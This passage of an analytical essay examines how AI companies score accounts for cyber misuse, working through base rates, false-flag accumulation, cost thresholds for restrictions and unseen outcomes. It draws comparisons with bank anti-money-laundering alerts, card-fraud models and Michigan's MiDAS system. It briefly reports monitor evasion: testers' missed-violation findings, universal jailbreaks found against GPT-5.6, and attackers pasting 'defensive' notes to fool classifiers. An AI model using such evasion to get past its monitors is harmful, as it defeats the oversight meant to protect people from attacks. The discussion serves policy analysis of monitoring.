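Hours of use are probably even weaker evidence. Suppose 40 percent of misused accounts are active mainly at night, against 25 percent of legitimate ones. A night-time account would then be 1.6 times as likely to be misused as the average account, but the probability would still be below 0.02 percent. Nearly all of these accounts would belong to night workers, parents of small children and people whose time zone the company has guessed wrong.

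Weak signals can add up if they are independent. Five independent signals as strong as account age, added to the original flag, would raise the probability of misuse to about 69 percent. But the obvious signals are correlated. A new account also tends to have few conversations, a short payment history and no settled pattern of use, so treating these four traits as independent would mostly count newness four times.

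### How false flags accumulate

Frequent users are more likely to be flagged by mistake because each session is another chance for an error. Suppose each session has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, independent of the others. Someone who uses the model for 20 sessions has about a 2 percent chance of at least one false flag. A programmer who opens two sessions every working day would reach 500 in about a year, and the chance over 500 sessions is about 39 percent (1 − 0.999^500).

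A company can correct for this by measuring the proportion of sessions flagged instead of the number. OpenAI says a "high volume" of risky requests triggers its additional checks, which suggests a count, though its help page does not give the formula. New activity that seems risky can extend the checks, so someone who does this work every day could face them for much longer than an occasional user.

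In practice, errors are not independent, because people keep doing the same kind of work. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide on a blog about OpenAI's coding tool, collects users' reports of false flags. Common triggers include login code, cookies, network protocols and programs that read binary files. If the classifier wrongly flags a developer who maintains a login library, it will probably do so again the next time they work on it.

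This clustering can cause a rule that looks very safe to fail. Suppose the company restricts any account with at least three flagged sessions out of 20, and the detector flags 30 percent of sessions on misused accounts. The rule catches about 965 of the 1,000 misused accounts. If every legitimate user has the same 0.1 percent chance of a false flag in each session, the rule restricts only about 11 of almost ten million legitimate accounts. Its precision is about 99 percent.

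If the average stays at 0.1 percent but all the false flags fall on the 1 percent of legitimate users who do security-related work, the detector flags 10 percent of their sessions. The rule then restricts about 32,000 of them, and its precision drops to 3 percent. An engineer who looked only at the average false flag rate would see no difference between the two cases. The 39 percent figure would also be wrong for every legitimate user, since most would never be flagged and a security worker would expect about 50 flags in 500 sessions.

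Repeated flags are good evidence of misuse only when a company compares a user with people who do similar work. Three flags that would be unusual for a schoolteacher may be routine for a malware analyst. To make that comparison, the company has to know or guess the user's occupation.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

A flag that is usually wrong can still justify some restriction. The decision depends on the probability p of misuse, the harm H that the restriction does to a legitimate user, and the loss L that it averts when the user is misusing the model.

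If the company restricts the account, it expects to do harm of (1 − p) × H, because the user may be legitimate. If it leaves the account alone, it expects a loss of p × L. Restricting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose a short delay costs a legitimate user $1 worth of time, and delaying an attacker prevents $500 in losses. Delaying flagged users is then justified if more than 1 in 501 of them, or about 0.2 percent, are attackers. The invented detector's flags are correct 0.9 percent of the time, so the delay is justified. Delaying every flagged account would cost legitimate users about $100,000 and prevent $450,000 in losses.

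Suppose a ban costs a legitimate user $2,000 in lost work and prevents $20,000 in harm when the user is malicious. Banning flagged accounts is then worthwhile only if more than about 9 percent of them are malicious, and the same flag falls well short of that. Banning every flagged account would cost legitimate users about $200 million and prevent $18 million in harm. A flag with such low precision can therefore justify a short delay but not a ban.

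The hardest cases are those where L might be enormous. OpenAI's threat model includes an intrusion into international banking systems that costs billions of dollars. Suppose a ban would prevent a misused account from possibly causing a $5 billion loss. If the chance of that loss were 1 in 10,000, L would be $500,000 and the ban would pass the test even at 0.9 percent. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, L would be $50,000 and the ban would fail at that rate. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't settle these cases, and people who disagree about bans may really disagree about how likely such a loss is.

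Milder measures make the disagreement less important. Suppose the company could avert $480,000 of that $500,000 by withdrawing only advanced cybersecurity help, at a cost of $300 to a legitimate user. This would be justified if the chance of misuse were above about 0.06 percent, so a 0.9 percent chance is easily enough. A ban would avert only another $20,000 and cost a legitimate user another $1,700, so the chance of misuse would have to be nearly 8 percent to justify going that far. A company should therefore compare the extra harm a ban averts with the extra cost it imposes, relative to the next mildest measure. Someone who fears catastrophe can still oppose banning people on weak evidence.

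L must also include only the loss that the restriction prevents. If the attacker can switch to another company's model the same afternoon, L may be close to zero even when the planned crime is serious. A company can easily underestimate H. If it counted only a lost $20 subscription, it would set the threshold for the $20,000 ban at 0.1 percent and ban everyone the detector flagged. The company also doesn't bear most of the losses from an attack, so a purely commercial calculation could set the threshold too low or too high.

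The formula is open to objection because it treats harms to different people as interchangeable. A delay spread over 100,000 users and a ruined business may come to the same total, but the business's owner did nothing to deserve a larger share of the harm. The formula also requires p to be an actual probability, so a label such as "higher risk" cannot go into it until someone has measured how often accounts with that label are misused.

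### Codex users and the weaker model

Whether graduated restriction spares legitimate users depends on the alternative. Restricting a few accounts clearly does less harm than refusing vulnerability research to everyone. But a company can also judge each request without restricting the account. Compared with that, an account-level restriction may burden legitimate users more, because it continues after the suspicious request is over.

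OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 with a safeguard that rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying subscriber described working normally through the morning of February 12 and then finding the model slower and noticeably different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering. The rerouting happened again later, even though the subscriber had by then verified their identity with OpenAI.

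In another Hacker News discussion, started by the user usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had led OpenAI to wrongly flag some people for cyber abuse and that it appeared to be fixed. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false triggers were locking people out. The subscriber's log is good evidence that rerouting happened, but the only evidence given for the bug is the commenter's word, and none of these posts shows how many people it affected.

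OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes the safeguard in general terms. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and says it expected a "very small portion" of traffic to be affected. Affected accounts could regain the better model by joining the trusted access program. The documentation does not discuss the reported bug, but it confirms that only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice at first, so a user might have missed the change.

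A small share of traffic can still include many people. If rerouting affected 0.5 percent of accounts on a service with a million users, 5,000 people would get a weaker model than the one they chose. The change would be hard to notice because they would get worse answers instead of refusals. A developer might spend an afternoon correcting poor code and think the prompt caused the errors.

A bug also makes every flag weaker evidence. If a bug caused the hypothetical detector to flag an extra 5 percent of accounts at random, its likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to about 15, and only about 0.15 percent of its flags would be correct. Fixing the software would prevent new errors, but the company would also have to delete the old flags so that they don't count against people later.

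OpenAI recognized that verification did not suit everyone and announced in its documentation that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks "in most cases". The July help page for GPT-5.6 still describes account-level checks, but they are milder. A flagged user now sees a message and waits, and can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model. OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently. The later version is much easier to defend under the threshold rule, because a visible delay harms an honest user less than an unexplained decline in quality.

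### What a good record costs an attacker

A good score could be informative about intent because honest users build a good record through their ordinary work, while an attacker has to put in extra time to build one and loses it if the company bans the account.

OpenAI expects its safeguards to slow down a biological attacker through frequent refusals or bans, because such an attacker needs repeated help. In cybersecurity, an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak at every turn would need exponentially more effort as a long operation went on. Account-level enforcement adds to that effort if each failed attempt damages a record that took months to build.

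Attackers can buy or steal accounts, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of good intent. In the invented population, a clean record cuts the odds of misuse to about a tenth, because 99 percent of legitimate accounts have one and only 10 percent of misused accounts do. If half of the attackers who would have been flagged went unnoticed by using accounts in good standing, 55 percent of misused accounts would have clean records. A clean record would then cut the odds by less than half. If the company catches someone misusing a stolen account, the flag may count against the rightful owner.

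The attackers most likely to take the trouble to evade scoring are those with the most money and patience, who may also be the most dangerous. Scoring is still useful because it can stop many less determined people. But multiplying the number of people it stops by the damage a well-funded criminal group could do would overstate the harm it prevents.

A good record is even easier to keep when the monitor misses an attack, because the attack adds nothing to the account's record. In one test of GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, outside testers spent 2,151 hours looking for violations it did not catch and submitted 279 reports, of which expert reviewers confirmed 132. The UK's AI Security Institute later found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and real-time verdicts, which a real attacker could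 not, and OpenAI worked to block each reported method. The results still suggest that some skilled attackers could misuse the model and keep a spotless record.

Users can make statements about themselves with almost no effort. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, advises developers to add a note to their project declaring that all of its security work is defensive. This is sensible advice for someone who is repeatedly flagged by mistake, but an attacker can paste in the same note, so it becomes weaker evidence the more a classifier relies on it. OpenAI's help page similarly suggests describing a defensive goal, but warns that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

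### Outcomes the company never sees

All of these calculations require knowing which users were harmless, but a company seldom finds out whether someone it restricted was harmless. If it bans the account, it can't observe the later conduct that might have shown the ban was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the decision determines which outcomes the decision-maker sees.

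A low rate of successful appeals can make a very inaccurate system look good. Suppose the company bans all 100,890 flagged accounts in the invented population. About 99 percent of the bans are wrong, but most of the people affected give up, open an account with a competitor or have no way to prove that they meant no harm. If 3,000 owners appeal successfully, the company could report that it reversed 3 percent of its bans, and a reader might mistake this for the error rate.

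Outsiders can't judge a flagged user's intent from a public complaint. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber denied having done anything that could reasonably count as cyber abuse and asked what had triggered the warning. The subscriber may well be right, but an attacker could write the same post.

OpenAI collects reports of false positives through a feedback command in Codex. According to Vaughan, an OpenAI engineer confirmed that these reports help train the classifier. They are useful for finding gross errors, such as when a developer reported being flagged while tidying the interface of their own program. But they come only from people who notice a restriction and report it, and silent rerouting would have kept many users from noticing. If a company accepted every report as true, attackers could use false reports to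 train its classifier not to flag them.

The same problem affects recall. OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6 included conversations that its investigators had already found and wanted the monitor to catch, along with borderline production cases and synthetic examples. Such a test can measure whether the monitor recognizes known kinds of misuse, but not how much misuse both the monitor and the investigators missed, so recall could be lower in the real world than in the test.

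If a company retrains its detector on past enforcement decisions, the detector's errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose reviewers have often banned people who work on login code because the first detector flagged them. A new detector trained on those bans will learn that login code predicts a ban, and it may predict the reviewers' decisions very well even though nobody has checked whether the banned users were dangerous.

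Mild restrictions lose less information than bans because an account under closer monitoring continues to produce evidence. If the account is used only for ordinary debugging for several months, a reviewer can reasonably lower its score. A company could also choose flagged accounts at random and have experts investigate them thoroughly, whether or not the owners complained. In the invented population, a sample of 1,000 would contain about nine misused accounts, so the investigators would have to read the conversations of about 991 innocent people. They would sometimes be unable to determine a user's intent, but the company could learn from even a rough result whether the precision of its flags was closer to 1 percent or to 40 percent.

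## What anti-money-laundering monitoring shows about false alarms

Banks have watched their customers for rare wrongdoing for much longer than AI companies have. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required US banks to keep records on customers and report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1996 banks have also had to report activity they merely find suspicious. The common claim that 90 to 95 percent of the alerts from this monitoring are false is roughly right for large US banks, but it reflects analysts' judgments of the alerts, not how many customers were innocent.

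### From a cash deposit to a closed account

Suppose a baker deposits $9,500 in cash every Monday and Thursday. When the baker opened the account, the bank assigned a risk rating, probably a fairly high one because the business handles a lot of cash. Software compares the baker's transactions with rules. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, describes some rules that look for known patterns of crime and others that check whether customers behave consistently. The baker's deposits trigger an alert because criminals often split up cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, which is known as structuring.

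An analyst reads the alert and looks for an explanation. If the baker's insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises, frequent deposits make sense and the analyst closes the alert. In the process PwC (2019) describes, the bank then counts the alert as a "false positive" and does no further work on it. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that makes the reports available to law enforcement.

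The bank may also close the account. The law requires only a report, but if the bank keeps the baker as a customer, it has to keep paying analysts to review the same kind of deposits.

### Where the 90 to 95 percent figure comes from

The figure spread partly through companies that sell monitoring software. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, Furst attributed it to a report by PwC, which advises banks. Another vendor, NetGuardians, cited the consulting firm McKinsey for a figure of more than 90 percent in a release carried by FF News. Swift gives a wider range of about 70 to 95 percent and warns that the data are hard to collect. The claim traces back to consultants' estimates, and people usually repeat it without saying how many banks or alerts it is based on.

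A survey with a known method supports the upper end of the range. *Getting to Effectiveness* presents a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, 96 percent of alerts led to no report. The true share is uncertain because several alerts can contribute to one report, and some reports start with a tip from a bank employee.

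This figure is the share of alerts that were false (the complement of precision), although bankers call it a false positive rate. Calculating the actual false positive rate would require knowing how many honest customers the 19 banks had and how many of them triggered an alert.

Even as a measure of precision, the survey figure depends on analysts' judgment. If an analyst believes a launderer's cover story, the bank records a correct alert as false. Some false alerts are also counted as correct, because a report expresses suspicion and does not establish guilt.

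Most false alerts do the customer very little harm. The baker probably never learns that an analyst looked at the deposits. A flag from an AI company's monitor can pause or block an answer before any person has looked, so false alarms could harm honest users much more there, even at the same precision.

The surveyed banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $150 per alert. This overstates the cost of reviewing one alert, because the money also paid for other work, such as filing 5.2 million cash reports. But it helps explain why an AI company that charges $20 a month would rather automate its reviews, since a $150 review would use up more than seven months of a subscriber's payments.

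### Reports that nobody follows up

An unused report is a different problem from a false alert. The analyst may have been right about the customer even if the police had no time to investigate or already knew.

Among the surveyed banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to an inquiry. Applying that median to all 640,000 reports would give about 26,000 inquiries from 16 million alerts, or one for every 625 alerts. The Bank Policy Institute has an interest in showing that the rules waste banks' money. Counting inquiries can also miss some uses of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank that filed the report.

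Investigators describe the reports as much more useful. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, of more than 5,000 staff at six federal agencies. It found that 72 percent had used bank reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service reported that the main subject had a related filing in more than 83 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years.

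Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose banks file 100,000 reports, each on a different person, and investigators bring 1,000 cases, 830 of them against someone named in a report. Then 83 percent of the cases are against someone named in a report, but less than 1 percent of the reports name someone who faces a case. The first percentage resembles recall and the second precision. The tax investigators' figure also includes routine cash reports, and a related filing may not have started the case or helped to solve it.

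Reports can also be useful in bulk. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FinCEN analyzed 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 mentioned earlier FinCEN guidance. Telling banks what to look for may have produced better reports, although banks that noticed such transactions for other reasons could have cited the guidance too.

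Cutting the number of reports would also lose some information. GAO reported in 2020 that doubling the dollar thresholds would have reduced the number of suspicious activity reports filed in 2018 by 21 percent, and law enforcement agencies worried about losing those reports.

The survey's figures on risk ratings are the closest match to an AI company's higher-risk accounts. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk. In 2017, a median of roughly 6 percent of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report, and 0.3 percent of a police inquiry. The banks therefore usually found nothing suspicious enough to report about a customer they had rated high risk, so the rating alone would have been a poor reason to close an account.

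### Why banks report too much

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a model in which banks report so many honest customers that they lose investigators' attention. In the model, banks do this because the government fines them if investigators uncover laundering they did not report, but not for reporting an honest customer. A report also can't convey everything the bank knows, so investigators see mainly whether the bank filed one.

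Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions and 100 of them are laundering. Its monitoring produces a warning for 90 percent of the laundering and 10 percent of the legitimate transactions, which makes 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones. About 8.3 percent of transactions with a warning are laundering, compared with 0.11 percent of those without one. Writing a report costs the bank $50. If the bank doesn't report a case of laundering, there is a 10 percent chance that investigators will discover it anyway and impose a fine. The bank saves money by reporting a transaction when:

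probability of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

The fine determines what the bank does:

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $6,000 | Nothing | No reports |
| About $6,000 to $446,000 | The 1,080 transactions with a warning | 8.3% |
| Above about $446,000 | All 10,000 transactions | 1% |

Above the upper limit, investigators who pick a report at random do no better than if they had picked a transaction at random. This example leaves out the cost of monitoring and fixes the chance of discovery. In Takáts's full model, the government chooses how hard to investigate, but the result is similar. As fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to the level they would have reached with no useful reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because banks still pay for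 monitoring and paperwork.

The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. More harm makes the government investigate harder, which raises its chance of discovering a missed case. If that chance rose from 10 to 50 percent in the example, the upper limit on fines that keep reports selective would drop from $446,000 to about $89,000. A $200,000 fine would then make the bank report everything.

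Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption from them for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. A fee of $50 would double the cost of reporting and so double the upper limit. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole without weakening the incentive much.

The US record fits the model but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly increase in reports from banks more than doubled, from about 20,000 before the September 11, 2001, attacks to about 45,000 afterward. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but the peak came before both FinCEN's first fines for failing to report and the Patriot Act, which tightened the rules after the attacks. Broader measures of fines were already rising, but prosecutors may also have turned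 to other crimes.

The number of reports has kept growing, from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap note that it is hard to tell from the data how much of this growth comes from defensive reporting and how much from better detection, more fraud and new filing duties for businesses other than banks.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure can also improve reporting. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after inspections with uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which predicts harm only when the pressure is excessive, but it suggests that an increase in reports is not always noise.

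The incentive can also come from how examiners measure success. In the *Testimony of Greg Baer* to a US Senate committee in January 2018, Baer complained on behalf of the banking industry that examiners judged large banks by the number of alerts and reports, without knowing whether any had helped catch a criminal. An AI company that rewards its safety team only for recall would create a similar problem.

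### How much criminal money banks stop

Ronald Pol, a critic of anti-money-laundering controls, argues that they achieve very little. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 percent. Banks and other businesses spend about $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times the amount intercepted. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the share that criminals keep at up to 99.95 percent, though Pol cautions that the findings cannot be definitive.

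Other estimates of the share of criminal money seized are also low. Judge and Kashyap cite 0.2 percent from the United Nations and 1.1 percent from Europol, the European Union's police agency, and say that the system performs "abysmally" by this measure. But they consider it a poor measure on its own, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists and a system that deterred most laundering would have little left to seize.

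Controls can also hurt criminals without seizing their money. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (Moneyness, 2023) draws on a study of six Dutch operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia. Brokers exchanged small notes for €500 notes and paid couriers to carry about €300,000 at a time in modified suitcases. This cost 10 to 15 percent of the money, compared with perhaps 0.5 percent for a bank transfer. If bank controls forced the traffickers to smuggle cash, the controls greatly raised their costs even when the police seized nothing.

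This is good evidence that interception is not the only benefit. It is weaker evidence that the benefits exceed the costs, since the six operations that the police caught may not be typical, and a 15 percent cost may still leave a drug trafficker with a large profit. International rules against laundering in one place can also cause it to take hold elsewhere, according to research co-authored by the economist Alessandro Peri and described by his university, the University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

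The number of accounts an AI company bans is a similarly limited measure of success, because it leaves out attackers who gave up and includes those who moved to another company's model.

### Customers whom banks stop serving

A bank can also avoid investigation costs by dropping a whole class of customers, which is known as de-risking. Suppose a small firm that sends migrants' wages to Somalia brings a bank $2,000 a year and costs $5,000 a year to monitor. The bank has a reason to close the account even if it believes the firm is honest. A lower false alarm rate would help only if it also made monitoring cheaper.

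The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks with little business in the United States as the customers most affected by de-risking. It named profitability as the main reason banks dropped them, and compliance costs as one of the influences on profitability. Migrants often rely on these small transmitters to send money home, so they can lose the service even though no bank has judged their conduct.

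People near the Mexican border face a similar problem because cash and cross-border payments are common there. In a 2018 report, GAO used a survey to estimate that 80 percent of banks in the southwestern border region had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. The same estimated share limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers attracted closer oversight. Some of the closed accounts may have belonged to criminals, so the figure doesn't measure how many honest people lost one. The refusals are closer to de-risking, since banks were avoiding the scrutiny that came with a type of customer.

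In another GAO review that year, 15 of 18 charities running US-funded humanitarian projects also reported banking problems, such as delayed or refused transfers, somewhere in their global work over the previous five years.

De-risking can make crime harder to see. Judge and Kashyap point out that launderers tend to use the weakest part of the system, and that federal supervision is much looser for money transmitters than for banks. If honest customers move to less supervised services along with criminals, investigators lose some of the records that bank monitoring is meant to provide.

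### Changes to the US rules in 2026

US regulators have proposed judging banks' anti-money-laundering programs more by results. On April 7, FinCEN (2026) proposed a reform that it said would reduce the burden on banks. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes it as a shift from following procedures toward measurable effectiveness and useful information for law enforcement. Other bank regulators proposed matching rules, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

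This resembles Takáts's advice to reduce penalties for missed cases, and it could make banks less inclined to report everything. But it does not create a penalty for reporting honest customers. FinCEN also still imposes large fines, such as the $125 million penalty in August on the brokerage UBS Financial Services for willful violations.

In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) was still advertising advice on preparing for a final rule. If regulators adopt the proposal unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after they issue it (K2 Integrity, 2026), so a rule issued in December 2026 would apply from December 2027.

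FinCEN made a separate proposal on November 17, under which banks would no longer have to identify the people who own or control a company again each time it opened another account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN had already granted banks this relief. Banks could still ask for more information when it would help them manage risk.

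Regulators have also begun to act on account closures. On October 14 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a review of the nine largest. Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) reports that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business. The restricted industries included coal and firearms. The comptroller, Jonathan Gould, went further, calling the report "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then acted against the banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

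The review concerned policies meant to protect banks' reputations, so it is not evidence of how often money-laundering controls cause honest people to lose their accounts. The review may still change banks' incentives. A bank that expects trouble for closing an account unfairly has a reason to check its evidence, a reason it lacks under a system that punishes only missed crimes. A remittance firm dropped because it costs too much to monitor may benefit less, since the bank can cite a financial reason.

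### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Serious wrongdoing is rare in both banking and AI use, so even good detectors produce many false alarms. In an extreme case, the 19 banks' checks against sanctions lists, a median of only 0.00004 percent of results were true matches, or about four in ten million. AI companies don't publish a comparable figure, and misuse may be much more common than true sanctions matches.

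AI companies also face lopsided penalties, as banks do, though less formal ones. A company that helps an attacker may face public blame, while one that wrongly restricts a subscriber may lose only a monthly fee. Banks' experience suggests that this imbalance can push a company to restrict too many people even if its detector is good.

Lawmakers and AI companies both have a reason to keep their rules vague. Takáts explains that US law deliberately leaves "suspicious" undefined so that launderers can't plan around it, as they do with the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. If an AI company announced a limit of five exploit requests a day, attackers would probably stop at four. But vague rules also make it harder for honest people, such as a baker depositing cash or a new security analyst, to avoid being flagged.

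The comparison is weaker on who receives the alarm. Banks have a legal duty to report suspicious activity to FinCEN, which can combine reports from many banks. The account scoring that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mainly enforces their own policies, and each company decides what to do about its own users. A wrongly flagged user therefore doesn't automatically enter a government database, but no outside investigator routinely checks the suspicion, and one company may miss an attack spread across several companies' models.

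An AI company receives its own alarms, so it also bears some of the cost of sending too many. If a person has to review each flag, the expense discourages weak flags, as Takáts's reporting fee would. If restrictions are automatic, the company can downgrade 100,000 accounts almost for free, so it may restrict far more people on weak evidence than it would if someone had to read each case.

A bank may also have less time to act than an AI company, because money can leave an account within minutes and be impossible to recover. The bank may therefore have to stop a payment it suspects is fraudulent before anyone can find out whether the customer is honest. An AI company can't take back a harmful answer either, but a serious cyber operation is likely to take many turns, so the company can often withhold the most dangerous help and keep watching the account before deciding whether to ban it.

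## What fraud scoring in payments and public benefits shows

Banks that score card payments for fraud usually learn whether they were right, because customers report purchases they did not make and the bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. People who run money-laundering checks or AI misuse detection seldom find out. Benefit agencies also score people for fraud, but they get much worse feedback than banks, and the consequences for the people they flag are often much harsher. Agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and Amsterdam dropped a far more careful system after a pilot.

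### How a bank scores a card payment

Suppose a nurse normally uses a card to buy groceries in the early evening, and one night someone uses it at 3 a.m. to buy a €900 phone in another country. The bank must approve or decline the payment almost immediately. Its software checks details of the purchase, such as the amount, the hour, the kind of merchant and the device that read the card. It can also compare the purchase with the card's history, such as the average amount, the usual hour, the typical time between purchases and the number of days on which the nurse has used the card.

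AI companies can see similar signals, but they are stronger evidence in card fraud. The culprit there is usually someone other than the card's owner, so a break with the owner's habits points to a thief. A 3 a.m. purchase is suspicious if the cardholder always shops in the evening, but not if the cardholder works nights. An AI company could use the same comparison to spot a stolen account. It would help much less against an attacker who opened the account, because that person may have used it for attacks from the start.

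Chargebacks and fraud reports give banks something close to ground truth, since cardholders have money at stake and can check their own statements. These labels contain some errors, because people overlook small thefts and sometimes dispute purchases they really made. Banks also face the selective labels problem, since a declined payment never produces a chargeback that would show whether it was fraudulent, but they can text the cardholder to ask about the purchase. The victim of a phishing email has no way of knowing which company's model wrote it, so they can't report it to that company.

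### What card history added at one bank

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested how much a card's history helps predict fraud. The Spanish bank BBVA gave them about 900 million transactions covering roughly three years. Customers had reported about 123,000 of these, or 1 in 7,400, as fraudulent use of a card number. That rate is close to the 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier for misused AI accounts.

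The researchers trained a model on details of each purchase and the card's history, then tested it on 1.85 million other transactions. They set their models to catch about 89 percent of the fraud. They also tried a version that gave more weight to large payments.

| System | Precision | Legitimate payments flagged | Cost of false alarms to the bank | Cost of missed fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 12% | 289,124 | €319,000 | €125,000 |
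| Purchase details only | 19% | 162,302 | €96,000 | €819,000 |
| Purchase details and card history | 41% | 53,592 | €39,000 | €639,000 |
| Details and history, weighted by amount | 22% | 133,254 | €184,000 | €72,000 |

Adding history to purchase details cut false alarms by two-thirds. This is good evidence that past conduct helps separate harmful users from harmless ones, at least when someone can check the outcomes.

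The most precise version would still have cost BBVA more than its existing system, because the frauds it missed were larger. Weighting by amount fixed that and saved about €190,000 in total, but it flagged more than twice as many legitimate payments. An AI company that worries most about catastrophic misuse faces the same choice between missing the most harmful cases and flagging more legitimate users.

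The cost figures count only the bank's losses. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half the value of wrongly declined payments would go elsewhere and that the bank would lose a 1.75 percent fee on it. Declining a legitimate €100 payment therefore costs the bank about 88 cents, however much trouble it causes the customer. The merchant may lose far more. In a 2015 industry report they cite, 32 percent of shoppers stopped using a merchant after a declined payment.

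The model's 41 percent precision would not hold across all of BBVA's customers, because the test used only cards with at least one known fraud, and about 1 in 43 of the test transactions was fraudulent. If the model flagged the same 3 percent of legitimate payments on every card, its precision would fall to about 0.4 percent. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on cards with no fraud, but the researchers had not yet tried it on live payments.

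### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes a system of fixed rules. When MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, received a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person denied intending to mislead anyone.

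MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS could take their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and missed a questionnaire that the agency posted to an online account in 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

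Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator, or about 70 percent overall, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The often-quoted figure of 93 percent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some cases.

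In most of the reversed cases, the agency found that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often flagged a real problem with a claim but wrongly classified it as fraud, since it had no way to test the person's intent.

Other fraud findings came from wrongly averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if the person earned $462 in every week of unemployment. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency progress report on cases that staff had handled, attributed 72 percent of reversals to this practice.

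Human involvement did not prevent these errors, because staff could apply the same rules as the computer. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed, but it also suggested that examiners get a manager's approval whenever they disagreed. That extra step would have made it easier to accept a bad finding than to reject it.

Few people filed official complaints. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7 percent, so they revealed few of the agency's errors.

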